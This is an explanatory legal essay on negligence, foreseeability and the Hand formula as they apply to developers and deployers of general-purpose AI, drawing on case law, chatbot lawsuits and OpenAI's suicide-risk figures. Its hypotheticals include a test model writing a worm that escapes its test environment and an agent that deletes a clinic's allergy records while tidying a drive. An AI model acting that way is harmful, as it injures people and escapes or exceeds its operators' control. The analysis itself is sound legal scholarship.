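# Foreseeable Misuse and Context of Use: Negligence Law and Deployers of General-Purpose AI

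## Negligence law and the general-purpose deployer

A person or company is negligent when it fails to take reasonable care and so injures someone to whom it owed that care. The injured person can sue for compensation. Negligence is part of tort law, which covers civil wrongs that do not depend on a contract, and judges in the United States, England and Canada have made most of its rules case by case. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that everyone has a general duty of care by default, and that a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty therefore applies to companies that build or run AI systems without any new legislation. How judges and juries will apply it to them is much less clear, and much of the doubt is about what counts as foreseeable.

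### The elements of a claim

The injured person, called the plaintiff, must prove each element of a negligence claim. The Arizona Supreme Court listed four in *Quiroz v. ALCOA Inc.* (2018), a suit over asbestos that a worker had allegedly carried home on his clothes: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a causal connection between the breach and the injury, and actual damages. Many lawyers count five because they split causation into factual cause and scope of liability. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted that split in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American tort law that courts often follow but are not required to.

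Suppose a father hands his young daughter a loaded shotgun, and she accidentally fires it and wounds a neighbour. The father, like nearly everyone, had a duty to act with reasonable care towards the people around him. He breached that duty, because a careful parent does not give a child a loaded gun. The neighbour's wound is the injury, and the breach was a factual cause of it, because without the breach the neighbour would be unhurt. The wound is within the scope of liability because the danger of an accidental shot is what made handing over the gun careless.

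Now suppose that the girl drops the gun on the neighbour's foot instead of firing it. Duty, breach, factual cause and injury are all still present, but the neighbour loses. An unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much, so the injury has nothing to do with what made the father's act careless. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, calls this the classic illustration of the rule. He also notes the awkward fact that the harm falls outside the scope of liability even though anyone can foresee that a child might drop something heavy.

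Foreseeability can matter to three of these elements. For duty, a judge may ask whether the defendant should have anticipated harm to people in the plaintiff's position. For breach, a jury weighs how likely and how severe a reasonable person would have expected the harm to be against the burden of preventing it. For scope of liability, also called proximate cause or remoteness, the court asks whether the plaintiff's injury was one of the risks that made the conduct careless.

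In the United States a judge rules on duty, while breach usually goes to the jury, so a judge who treats foreseeability as part of duty can end a lawsuit before any jury hears it. Zipursky reports that the drafters of the Restatement thought judges were too often using duty to decide questions that belonged to the jury. They therefore removed foreseeability from duty and, as Steenson (2023) summarises their approach, placed it "squarely" within breach. Arizona's courts had already dropped it from duty in 2007, though in *Quiroz* they declined to adopt the rest of the Restatement's scheme. Other states still treat foreseeability as part of duty. English judges do too when they face a new kind of case, and they also ask whether the parties stood in a close enough relationship and whether a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. An AI company that argues the harm was unforeseeable may therefore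 win before trial in one state but have to persuade a jury in another.

The father cannot defend himself by proving that the danger never occurred to him. Zipursky notes that under the Restatement it is enough that a reasonable person would have foreseen the risk, and that reasonable care sometimes includes taking steps to find out how probable an injury is. The second point is important for a company that can test its own system before release.

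### Developers, deployers and downstream deployers

A developer is an organisation that trains an AI model, and a deployer is an organisation that puts an AI system into use. An AI system is a model together with whatever makes it usable, such as a chat window and content filters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts and drew on American and Australian government standards for its definitions, separates internal deployment, where an organisation's own staff use the system, from external deployment to customers or the public. A downstream deployer builds its service on a model that another organisation trained.

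Definitions of "developer" vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) uses the term for any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems. A hospital that adapted a bought-in model to its own records would be a developer under this definition but a downstream deployer under the narrower one. A court is unlikely to care much about the label and will look instead at what the organisation controlled and what it could have found out.

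One company can hold two of these roles. OpenAI trains the GPT models and runs ChatGPT, its public assistant, so it is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT. It also sells other businesses access to its models through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model and receive the answers. When a business builds a product this way, OpenAI is the developer and the business is the downstream deployer. In *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), an account of its September developer conference, OpenAI announced that outside developers could launch their services directly inside ChatGPT. A person using such a service is dealing with two deployers at once, and each can blame the other if something goes wrong.

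A hospital whose doctors use a bought-in model to summarise patient notes is only a deployer, as is a retailer that puts a bought-in chatbot on its website. Neither trained the model, and neither is likely to have run the developer's tests. But the hospital knows that its patients are ill and how a wrong summary could harm them, which the developer may never learn. The developer therefore often knows more about the model and the deployer more about how it is used, and courts have to decide how much each should have learned from the other.

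A company's role also affects which of its acts may be careless. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company whose researchers, while testing a new model, prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. The company has not deployed anything, so any negligence lies in how it developed the model. In another of their examples, the company's careless act is releasing a model without carefully checking it for misuse or fitting reasonable safeguards, and a criminal then uses the model to write the worm.

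### A system without a stated use

Power drills and medical devices each have a specific purpose. The maker can work out from that purpose who will use the product, where, and how it is likely to go wrong, and a court can judge misuse by how far the use departed from that purpose. AI systems with a narrow function fit this pattern. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), a paper on copyright, patent and tort law, gives the example of a medical diagnostic tool and connects it with the general principle that manufacturers are not liable for misuse they could not reasonably have foreseen.

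A public assistant has no such starting point. Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI as models or systems that can perform a variety of tasks, in contrast with narrow AI, which performs one task or a few similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. They say such systems often operate in "open-ended domains", where developers typically cannot anticipate and test every possible use. OpenAI markets its new personal assistants for a wide range of tasks. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December 2026, suggests that they might notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill, start a refund request for a television, look for apartments, rearrange the shifts at a volunteer event and help to build a website for a small business. Customers are not limited to these examples. OpenAI forbids some uses, including help with violence, but leaves all others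 open, and users can ask for a recipe or describe suicidal thoughts in the same chat window.

The number of users makes the problem more acute, because even very rare behaviour happens often at this scale. OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week in September 2026, and CTV News had reported on 31 July that, by the company's count, its models also reached more than two million businesses. If one ChatGPT user in a million does a certain dangerous thing in a given week, about 1,200 people do it.

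Both sides in a lawsuit can use this breadth. A plaintiff can argue that a company offering a system to everyone, for almost any purpose, must expect almost any use. The company can answer that knowing in general that some users will do harm is very different from foreseeing what a particular user will do. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI made a similar argument about a shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept" and think that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because making the defendant pay for it seems unfair. They also observe that AI companies and outside experts have warned publicly about serious misuse, which makes it harder to call that misuse a surprise.

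### Where the warnings appear

Much of that warning takes the form of four kinds of document.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, often something dangerous, such as finding flaws in software or helping a novice with biology that could produce a weapon. One common design, the uplift study, compares how well people do a task with the model's help and with, say, only an internet connection. The results can change a release. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models after they could not rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons.

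A red-team report describes deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave or to get around its safeguards. Testers act as hostile or reckless users and record what worked. A typical finding is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the system to produce material its safeguards should block.

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, limits and safeguards. It usually summarises capability evaluations and red-teaming, and it may be the only detailed account of the model's weaknesses that the developer gives downstream deployers.

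An incident database collects records of harms or near-harms involving AI systems, often from news reports. These records describe events that reportedly happened, whereas evaluations and red-team reports describe what could happen. Coverage is patchy, and Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on how common and severe AI harms are remains limited for most risks.

### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

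In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant was careless. Strict liability drops that requirement, so a defendant may have to pay even after taking every reasonable precaution. American courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect them to be slow to add AI to the list. Product liability is a separate body of rules for people who make or sell defective products, including those with unsafe designs or missing warnings. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider it a mixture of strict rules and rules that work much like negligence, in proportions that vary by state, though lawyers often describe it as strict. Foreseeability matters here too, because the Restatement's tests for a defective design or an inadequate warning depend on foreseeable risks.

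Most current suits over chatbots combine several of these theories. In *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), Kristie Carrier alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence. She adds claims for unfair competition and wrongful death and a survival action, which carries on a claim that the dead person could have brought. Adam Raine's parents had brought the same seven claims in the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*. In *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), Michael Lines keeps the four design and warning claims and adds negligent undertaking, which applies when a defendant takes on a protective task and performs it carelessly. Another suit against OpenAI leads with negligent entrustment, the claim that fits the father who handed over the shotgun.

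Plaintiffs plead both negligence and product liability mainly because it is unsettled whether a chatbot is a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues (2024) thought that courts usually did not treat software as a product unless it came inside a physical object. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over her son's death. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) read the ruling as accepting that the chatbot app was a product, because the complaint traced the harm to the app's design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question as still open, and notes that the parties settled before the court reached the merits. These readings differ less than they seem to, since a ruling at that early stage decides only whether a claim may proceed. A plaintiff who pleads only product liability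 could lose the whole case if the court decides that the chatbot is not a product, and one who pleads only negligence gives up the chance to win without proving carelessness. The same facts support both claims, so pleading both takes little extra work.

Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, counted more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users, and then 30 more complaints filed on a single day in September 2026. In the negligence claims, judges and juries will have to decide how closely an injury must match something the deployer could have anticipated, and how likely it must have looked beforehand. They will have to decide whether a deployer is liable when users break its rules or bring an assistant into a setting the company did not have in mind. They will also have to decide whose knowledge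 counts, since a deployer's own staff may have known nothing of a risk that a system card, a red-team report or a public incident record described in detail. If a published test result can later help a plaintiff prove that the company foresaw the harm, the company may have a reason to publish less or to avoid running the test.

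## How generally a harm may be described and still be foreseeable

A man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a public chatbot what to take for a sore back. It recommends ibuprofen, and he ends up in hospital with internal bleeding. His lawyer will argue that bad medical advice injured a user, which any company running a public chatbot should expect sooner or later. The company's lawyer will reply that nobody could have expected this, because the man had mentioned warfarin only once, forty messages earlier, under a foreign brand name that the model took for a vitamin. Both descriptions are accurate, and the court's choice between them will largely determine whether it finds the harm foreseeable.

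According to Witt and Savige's *Foreseeability Conventions* (2023), critics have complained for more than a century that a court can make virtually any consequence foreseeable or unforeseeable by how it describes what happened. Cardi, in *Purging Foreseeability* (2005), mentions a law teacher who thinks judges have distorted the concept so much that it might as well be called "strawberry shortcake". Abungu, in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026), expects the same dispute over AI agents, with plaintiffs describing the risk in general terms and developers pointing to a strange chain of events.

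Courts require that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that happened, but not exactly how it happened. It is hard to say how broad a "kind" is.

### Palsgraf and The Wagon Mound

Foreseeability at first helped plaintiffs establish a duty. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Benjamin Cardozo, a judge on New York's highest court, held that Buick owed care to a driver who bought his car from a dealer, because the company could foresee that a badly made car would injure whoever rode in it. A developer that sells a model to a hospital and never deals with the patients is in much the same position as Buick.

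Twelve years later, in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), Cardozo used foreseeability to rule against a plaintiff. Helen Palsgraf was standing on a railroad platform when two guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a parcel out of his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and the shock brought down scales some distance away, which struck her. She lost by four votes to three. Cardozo accepted that the guards might have been careless towards the man with the parcel, but reasoned that nothing about a small package wrapped in newspaper suggested danger to a woman far down the platform, so they had breached no duty to her. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," he wrote. Judge Andrews, in dissent, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large. He would have let a jury decide, guided by fairness and common sense, whether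 the guards' mistake was a proximate cause of her injury.

A broader description of the harm would have helped Palsgraf, because careless handling of passengers and their luggage can easily hurt somebody on a platform. Her injury became unforeseeable only when Cardozo asked about the danger to a person standing where she stood, from a parcel that looked like the one in her case.

English courts were more generous to plaintiffs at the time. In *Re Polemis* (1921), workers unloading a ship dropped a plank into the hold, a spark lit petrol vapour, and the ship burned. The Court of Appeal made the ship's charterers pay for the whole loss, though nobody could have foreseen a fire, because it resulted directly from a careless act. *Figuring Foreseeability* (Owen, 2009) contrasts this decision with *Palsgraf*, where the New York court denied recovery because the risk was unforeseeable.

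*The Wagon Mound (No 1)* (1961) brought English law closer to Cardozo's view. A ship of that name spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Hot metal set fire to cotton waste floating in the oil, and the wharf burned. The trial judge found that the people responsible for the ship could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf's slipways, as it did, but the Privy Council held on appeal that this was not enough. They were liable for the fire only if a reasonable person would have foreseen damage of that kind. This result depends on treating fouling and fire as different kinds of damage, since a category as broad as "damage to the wharf by oil" would have covered both.

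### Two men with burns

Writers usually pair *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) with *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964) to illustrate the rule, and the two cases also show its weakness.

In *Hughes*, Post Office workers in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole under a canvas shelter, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore. A lamp fell into the hole, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and an eight-year-old was severely burned. Nobody could have foreseen an explosion, but the House of Lords still found for the boy, because a child playing with a paraffin lamp might well burn himself, and the explosion was an unexpected way for that to happen.

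In *Doughty*, a worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of extremely hot molten liquid. A minute or two later, the heat set off a chemical change in the cover, and the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. His employer could have foreseen a splash, but nobody then knew that such a cover would react like this. The Court of Appeal refused to treat the eruption as a kind of splash and rejected the man's claim.

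The two decisions are hard to reconcile. Both plaintiffs were burned in an unexpected way by something that everyone knew could burn them. The worker in *Doughty* would probably have won if the judges had asked whether burns from molten liquid were foreseeable, and the boy in *Hughes* would have lost if they had asked about exploding lamps. In physical injury cases, later English courts have tended to describe the harm broadly. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council had left a rotting boat on its land, and two teenagers jacked it up to repair it. It fell on one of them and paralysed him. The Court of Appeal thought the council could have foreseen only that a child might fall through the rotten planks. The House of Lords held instead that the council should have foreseen children meddling with the boat and getting hurt. Lord Hoffmann explained that foreseeability is "not as to the particulars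 but the genus", meaning the general kind of harm.

American juries also look at the genus of harm when deciding whether the defendant was careless. Cardi imagines two equally drunk friends who drive home. One flattens a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, yet they were equally careless because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers. Proximate cause involves a closer look at what actually happened. Abungu notes that a plaintiff can lose at that stage because the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unforeseeable. Courts can be lenient toward plaintiffs at this stage too. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed someone while workers were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

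Section 29 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the rule behind the dropped shotgun example, gives courts a more disciplined way to choose the description. As Steenson puts the test, the harm must be of the same general type as the risks that made the conduct careless. A court can begin with what the defendant should have done differently and ask what that precaution was for. If the chatbot company was careless because its system never asked about other medicines, the relevant danger is a bad combination of drugs, and the harm to the man on warfarin falls within it however odd the brand name. If the company was careless only in failing to block instructions for making weapons, his bleeding is unrelated to the carelessness. This test removes much of the freedom to pick a convenient description, but according to the Restatement's own commentary on section 29, no rule fixes the right level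 of generality, and contested cases are left to the jury.

### How judges describe the harm when they rule on duty

A jury hears these arguments only if the judge first finds a duty, and American judges do not agree on how to describe the harm at that stage. Abungu relies on Cardi's 2011 survey of all American jurisdictions and reports that little has changed since. Most states that use foreseeability look at the particular facts, asking whether the defendant could have foreseen this plaintiff's injury or the specific risk to them. Others ask the seemingly more general question of whether the conduct created a class of risk that includes the plaintiff's injury, but judges often return to the details when they decide whether the injury fits. Only a handful of states consistently take a categorical approach, in which the judge asks whether that type of conduct creates some general range of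 harm and leaves the plaintiff's own injury for later.

The Restatement leaves foreseeability out of the duty question. Under section 7, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care, and a court may make an exception for a class of cases only if it states a principle or policy that justifies it. According to comment j, this makes judges give their real reasons. Iowa adopted this approach in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009). A couple had left a dismantled trampoline in their yard near a road, a storm blew part of it onto the road, and a driver swerved and crashed. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the Iowa Supreme Court sent it to a jury, which could reasonably find that the couple should have foreseen that wind might blow the trampoline onto the road.

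Courts in Wisconsin and Arizona no longer use foreseeability to decide whether a duty exists, and New Mexico and Kentucky have more recently done the same. This does not always help the plaintiff. Wisconsin's courts follow Andrews and hold that everyone owes care to everyone else, but Arizona's courts presume no duty, so the plaintiff has to find one in a recognised relationship or in public policy, which usually means a statute. The family in the suit over asbestos on a worker's clothes had neither and lost, although anyone who knew that asbestos was dangerous could have guessed that the worker would carry it home. An AI company that had no direct dealings with the person who was hurt may therefore be better off defending a suit in Arizona than in a state where foreseeability still counts.

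### Foreseeable harm without a duty

California judges use foreseeability and describe the harm in general terms, but plaintiffs can still lose there because foreseeability is only one of several considerations. These come from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), in which a guest badly cut his hand on a cracked tap that his host knew about and had not mentioned. The court held that everyone owes ordinary care unless policy clearly justifies an exception. In deciding whether it does, judges consider how foreseeable the harm was, how certain the plaintiff's injury is and how closely the conduct is connected with it. They also consider moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden on the defendant and the community, and the availability of insurance. The same court wrote in *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989) that "there are clear judicial days on which a court can foresee forever", acknowledging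 that foreseeability alone would set almost no limit on liability.

In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), other considerations outweighed foreseeability. Robert Kuciemba alleged that his employer had moved workers to his construction site after they may have been exposed to COVID-19, against a local health order. He caught the virus and passed it to his wife, who became gravely ill. California's Supreme Court agreed that an employer could foresee this, but held that employers owe no duty to prevent the virus from spreading to employees' households, mainly because of the wider consequences of imposing one. An enormous number of people could have sued, employers might have closed or slowed essential services to protect themselves, and courts would have had to work out where each person had caught a very common disease. Seven years earlier, in *Kesner v. Superior Court*, the court had found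 a duty to the households of workers who carried asbestos home.

An AI company sued in California will compare its case to *Kuciemba*. It can argue that it serves hundreds of millions of people, and that owing all of them a duty for every kind of bad answer would bring endless litigation and lead it to withdraw useful services. The plaintiff will compare the case to *Kesner*, arguing that the company's own product caused the harm, that the company can alter that product, and that its records may show what happened. *Kesner* seems the better comparison where a system has done something specific and traceable. It is a weaker comparison where the complaint is about a diffuse influence on a user who was also hearing similar things from friends and websites.

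### Abungu's case for broad categories

Abungu wants American judges to describe the harm broadly when they rule on duty in AI cases, and argues for this in several steps.

Abungu's argument starts with how engineers define a component, which is by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, ignoring the rest. An engineer designing a coffee machine considers water, beans and coffee, but not where the beans come from. Developers of AI models do something similar when they set a goal or a reward and let training determine how the model meets it. They gain accuracy and flexibility but give up knowing how the model reaches its results. They could have chosen decision trees or systems of written rules, which people can follow step by step, but these perform worse. Abungu concludes that a model's opacity results from the developer's choices and is not simply a property of the technology.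 The same is true of an agent's autonomy, because the developer decided to let it act without instructions for every situation.

The next step is that it would be unfair for a developer that has traded predictability for performance to escape liability because the result was unpredictable. American courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof to defendants whose own conduct made the facts hard to prove. One of Abungu's examples is *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters fired in the plaintiff's direction and he could not show whose pellet had hit his eye. The court required each hunter to prove that it was not his. Abungu adds that tort law has long protected people's bodies more strongly than their money, so the case for helping the plaintiff is best when the injury is physical.

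Abungu would change how judges decide duty because plaintiffs face their worst obstacle there. Juries already consider general kinds of risk when they decide breach, but in a state where judges decide duty on the particular facts, a judge can dismiss the suit before a jury sees it. Abungu therefore proposes that judges treat as foreseeable any personal injury, to anyone, that results from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of an autonomous agent, where misalignment means that the agent does something its makers or users did not intend. Judges in states that presume a duty could still deny one on policy grounds, but only in extraordinary cases, such as those that involve national security. Breach and proximate cause would stay as they are. The proposal covers only suits against developers, and only agents that can plan and carry out several steps with little or no supervision.

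The claim about design choices is the most doubtful part of the argument. No decision tree can draft a letter or book a flight from a plain request, so for much of what general-purpose systems do, the developer could only choose between an opaque model and no product. A jury may find it careless to release an opaque model, but that is a question of breach. The conclusion also does not depend on the claim. Under the Restatement, a developer whose agent creates a risk of physical injury owes reasonable care, whether or not anyone understands how the agent works. A judge in New York could adopt a broad category of harm for the same ordinary reasons, without a debate about neural networks.

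The argument also does not apply to most deployers, because they did not choose the model's architecture. A hospital that buys an agent, for example, chose to rely on a system it could not fully predict. This is a more familiar kind of decision, and *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) is mostly about it.

### Herbosch's view that the old rules mostly suffice

Herbosch thinks worries about foreseeability come from treating AI as more exceptional than it is. Negligence requires only that a category of harm be foreseeable. AI systems are widely known to make mistakes, and the harm a mistake can do is usually clear from the system's task. A diagnostic tool may misread a scan, and a self-driving car may crash. A deployer that relies on such a system knowingly takes a risk. The court can then ask the ordinary question of whether taking that risk was reasonable, given how well the system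 suited the task and how closely people supervised it.

Herbosch and Abungu are mostly discussing different stages of a lawsuit, so they disagree less than they first appear to. Herbosch deliberately discusses situations in which a duty already exists, such as a doctor's duty to a patient. The statement that a category is enough describes breach well, but if Cardi's survey is right, it does not describe how most states handle duty, a gap Abungu wants to close.

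Herbosch's confidence has a weaker basis for general-purpose systems, because it depends on the premise that current AI does specific tasks with readily identifiable dangers. An assistant that both drafts contracts and answers medical questions has no single task from which to predict the likely harm. Herbosch concedes that more autonomous systems could make even the category of harm unpredictable, and in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025) allows that rapid progress may require deeper reform. Herbosch may be conceding more than necessary, since an assistant with many uses has many foreseeable kinds of harm, and a court can consider them one use at a time. It becomes difficult, though, to show that the deployer should have guarded against the particular use at issue.

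### Does a broad category make everything foreseeable?

Abungu's proposal would leave the judge almost nothing to decide about foreseeability, because nearly every injury that an agent might cause involves misuse, malfunction or misalignment. Abungu answers that a developer that owes a duty can still avoid liability by persuading the jury that it took reasonable care or that the harm was too far removed from any carelessness.

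That is right about liability, but it omits the cost of litigation. A company that cannot end a suit early must hand over documents, make its engineers available for questioning and perhaps pay for a trial, and many will settle instead. How often this would happen is uncertain. Cardi, writing about a draft of the Restatement, expected that removing foreseeability from duty would change outcomes only at the margins. Judges would still end hopeless suits, but only by ruling that no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff, which is a harder standard to meet.

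The legal scholars Esper and Keating raise a different worry about removing foreseeability from duty. They argue that a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries is too demanding and produces no extra care, because nobody can guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu points out that courts would still consider foreseeability when deciding breach and proximate cause, and suggests that a wider duty might also encourage developers to choose more transparent designs. The first point seems to me enough to answer the worry. The second is speculative, given how much performance a developer would have to give up.

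Very broad descriptions of harm cause more problems once the analysis moves past duty. "Some user will come to harm" is true of every car and kitchen knife, and a jury cannot tell from it what the company should have done. The test in section 29 helps because it begins with a particular precaution. The precaution the plaintiff says was missing will usually suggest a description more specific than "an AI mistake hurt someone" but less detailed than a minute-by-minute account of the accident.

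### An agent tidies a shared drive

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, asks what unspoken limits apply when a user gives an agent an open-ended goal, such as turning $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The same question arises when a user asks an agent to tidy files. Suppose a company trains an agent and sells it to clinics. A receptionist tells it to tidy the clinic's shared drive, and it deletes a folder of patient records that includes a list of drug allergies. The next day a doctor prescribes penicillin to a woman who is allergic to it. She suffers a severe reaction and sues the company.

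Described most broadly, the harm is that an AI system's mistake injured someone. A more specific description is that an agent with the power to delete files removed records that the staff relied on, and a patient received the wrong treatment. A full description adds that the agent mistook the allergy list for an old copy of the holiday rota because the file names were alike, that the clinic's backup had failed that night, and that the doctor was a temporary replacement who had never met the patient. The company's chances of success on the question of duty depend on where the patient sues.

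| Approach to duty | Description the judge would use | Likely ruling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Particular facts (New York, for example) | Full detail | The company has a fair chance of winning before trial |
| Class of risk | Middle level, then whether this injury fits | Probably a duty, unless the details creep back in |
| Categorical (California) | Broad or middle level | Harm foreseeable, so the company argues policy |
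| Restatement (Iowa) | None at this stage | Duty presumed |
| Arizona | None at this stage | No duty unless she finds a statute or special relationship |
| Abungu's proposal | Broadest level | Duty, with almost no room for policy exceptions |

If the case reaches a jury, the woman will probably say that the agent should have asked for confirmation before it deleted anything permanently. That precaution is meant to prevent the loss of files that people need, which leads to the middle description. The similar file names and the failed backup then matter as little as the exploding paraffin did in *Hughes*. The company's best reply, which is closer to *The Wagon Mound*, is that a tidying tool threatens lost work and an allergic reaction is a different kind of harm. That argument would be respectable if the company had sold the tool only to estate agents, but it is weak because the company sells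 to clinics, where people use records to decide on treatment.

*Acting with AI* (2026) lists deviation from an assigned task alongside foreseeability among the factors that matter when an agent causes harm. The company may therefore also argue that the agent went beyond its instructions. That argument would be stronger if the agent had emailed the records to a stranger, because deleting files is an ordinary part of tidying a drive and deleting the wrong ones is an ordinary mistake.

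The clinic cannot dispute duty in the same way, because it owes its patients a duty of care whatever software it uses. On Herbosch's approach, its liability would depend on whether it was reasonable to give an agent the power to delete medical records and on how closely anyone checked the agent's work. Abungu's rule would not apply to the clinic, which did not develop the agent. It would not apply to the developer either if the clinic had noticed the loss in time and only had to pay to restore the files.

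## How likely a harm must be before a deployer must act

A company is not always negligent for failing to prevent a harm it foresaw. Every car maker knows that some of its customers will die on the road, but that knowledge alone does not make it negligent. The jury must also weigh the risk against the burden of preventing it. For the deployer of a public chatbot, the result can seem to depend on whether the jury considers one conversation or billions.

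### The Hand formula

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a pier in New York. A tug's crew was adjusting the lines of some nearby barges when she broke loose, drifted into a tanker whose propeller holed her, and sank. Her bargee, the man employed to look after her, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too, which would reduce what it could recover. He reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was careless if

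B < P × L.

The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic and crews were constantly moving barges, so Hand thought it fair to expect a bargee on board during daylight working hours.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the useful comparison is between a precaution's burden and the expected loss it would prevent. If a $4,000 alarm cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million fire from 2% to 1%, it prevents $10,000 of expected loss a year, and a careful owner buys it. Section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* lists the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions as the primary factors in reasonable care. Jurors rarely do this calculation. California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted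 in the defendant's situation.

### A cricket ball and an oil spill

In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball struck Miss Stone in the road outside her home. The batsman had hit it almost 100 yards, over a fence whose top stood 17 feet above the pitch. Witnesses could remember about half a dozen balls leaving the ground that way in some thirty years. The cricket club could foresee that it would happen again, but the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent, because the chance of a ball hitting anyone was so small that a reasonable person would have disregarded it.

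Lord Reid, unlike Hand, did not consider how hard an injury would be to prevent, only how likely it was and how serious it would be. He thought a club that could not play on a ground without creating a substantial risk should not play there at all.

In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), which arose from the fire in Sydney Harbour, Lord Reid had to explain his earlier reasoning. The wharf's owners had lost the first case after the judge found that nobody could have foreseen the oil catching fire. Proving otherwise would have made the owners look careless too, because their own men had been welding above the oil. The plaintiffs in the second case, who owned two ships that had burned at the wharf, did not have this problem. Their evidence persuaded the trial judge that a ship's engineer would have known that the oil could catch fire, though only in exceptional circumstances.

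The Privy Council found for the shipowners. Lord Reid explained that a reasonable person ignores a small but real risk only for a valid reason, such as the expense of removing it. The cricket club had such a reason, but the ship's engineer did not, because he only had to stop the spill, which was already illegal and was wasting the owner's oil. The risk of fire was therefore not one he could "brush aside as far-fetched".

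A chatbot deployer could rely on *Bolton* if the only way to prevent a very rare injury were to withdraw a feature that millions of people use, but not if an engineer could remove the danger in an afternoon.

### Rare in one conversation, near certain across all of them

Suppose one conversation in 100 million ends in a serious injury that the chatbot helped to cause. A clinic whose chatbot handles 10,000 conversations a year will almost certainly never have such a case. A deployer with 500 million conversations a week should expect about five every week, though it cannot know in advance who will be hurt. The chance of a week without any is about 0.7%.

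A defendant does not need to know which person will be harmed. In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1964), workmen digging up a London pavement guarded their trench with a long-handled hammer laid at an angle. A blind man's stick passed over the hammer, and he fell and lost most of his hearing. A light fence would have protected him. The board had no reason to expect him in particular, but about one person in 500 was blind, and the House of Lords held that it should have expected blind people to walk there alone.

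OpenAI published comparable figures for ChatGPT in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). It estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week, or about one in 670, have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI gave only percentages, but The Decoder applied the first to roughly 800 million weekly users and calculated a total of 1.2 million people a week.

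To produce the estimate, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, asked outside clinicians to review its definitions, and measured how often signs of them appeared in real traffic. It warned that the conversations are hard to detect, that catching enough real cases means accepting some false alarms, and that the figures might change materially. False alarms can matter a lot when the thing measured is rare. If the true share were 0.1%, a detector that caught 90% of those users and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of everyone else would flag about 1.5 million of 800 million users, more than half of them by mistake. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how far off the 1.2 million figure is in either direction.

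OpenAI has not since updated the percentage in its main posts on the subject. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported an audience of more than 900 million people a week, and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described a new safeguard. The old percentage would give 1.8 million people if applied to the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in September, but that percentage may no longer hold.

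These figures make it very hard for OpenAI to argue that it could not foresee suicidal users. But P is the probability that somebody is injured because the company left out a precaution, and no published figure comes close to measuring that. Most of the people counted would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and some may have been better off for talking to it.

### A worked case

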